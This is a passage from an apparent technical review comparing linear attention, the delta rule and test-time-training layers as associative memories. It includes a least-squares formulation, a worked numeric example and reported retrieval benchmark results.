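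The memory and linear-attention descriptions overlap. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) describes linear attention as a sum of memories, one for each key-value product. Liu and colleagues come close to this when they defend calling LaCT linear attention even with weight normalisation. They argue that "the query linearly reads from a state that accumulates key-value information", which would also fairly describe a memory.

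Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Switching Linear Attention*, use a definition that makes the relation exact. An associative memory is a function m, fitted while the model reads, for which m(kᵢ) is close to vᵢ for every stored pair. If K and V contain the keys and values as rows, the best linear fit by least squares is

W = (KᵀK)⁻¹KᵀV.

Linear attention uses KᵀV without the inverse that would correct for overlap between keys. In the earlier example, two tokens have the same key and the values 3 and 5. Least squares, with the inverse restricted to the direction of the keys, gives their average, 4. The delta rule keeps only the latest value, 5, and linear attention adds the two values to get 8.

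On this definition, a TTT layer that works like linear attention may still be a memory. The likeness suggests a cruder memory than the designers intended, one that adds new values without correcting old ones. How well such a layer retrieves information has to be tested directly. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, four fast-weight models with 760 million parameters had losses within 0.0047 nats per token of each other late in long texts, a difference of about 0.5% in perplexity. Yet the best of them scored 27.9% on a set of retrieval tests, 2.1 points more than a counterpart that differed only in keeping a separate memory for each layer.

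*GradMem* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which small models read a list of key-value pairs and return the exact value for a given key. It compares LaCT and the original linear TTT layer with a method that writes the whole context into a few memory vectors by gradient descent. With one writing step, that method did about as well as the linear TTT layer and worse than the best LaCT models on longer lists. With more steps, the method did best overall, despite its much smaller memory. Running the same test on the six reduced versions of LaCT would show whether the parts that hardly affected perplexity help the layer retrieve values.
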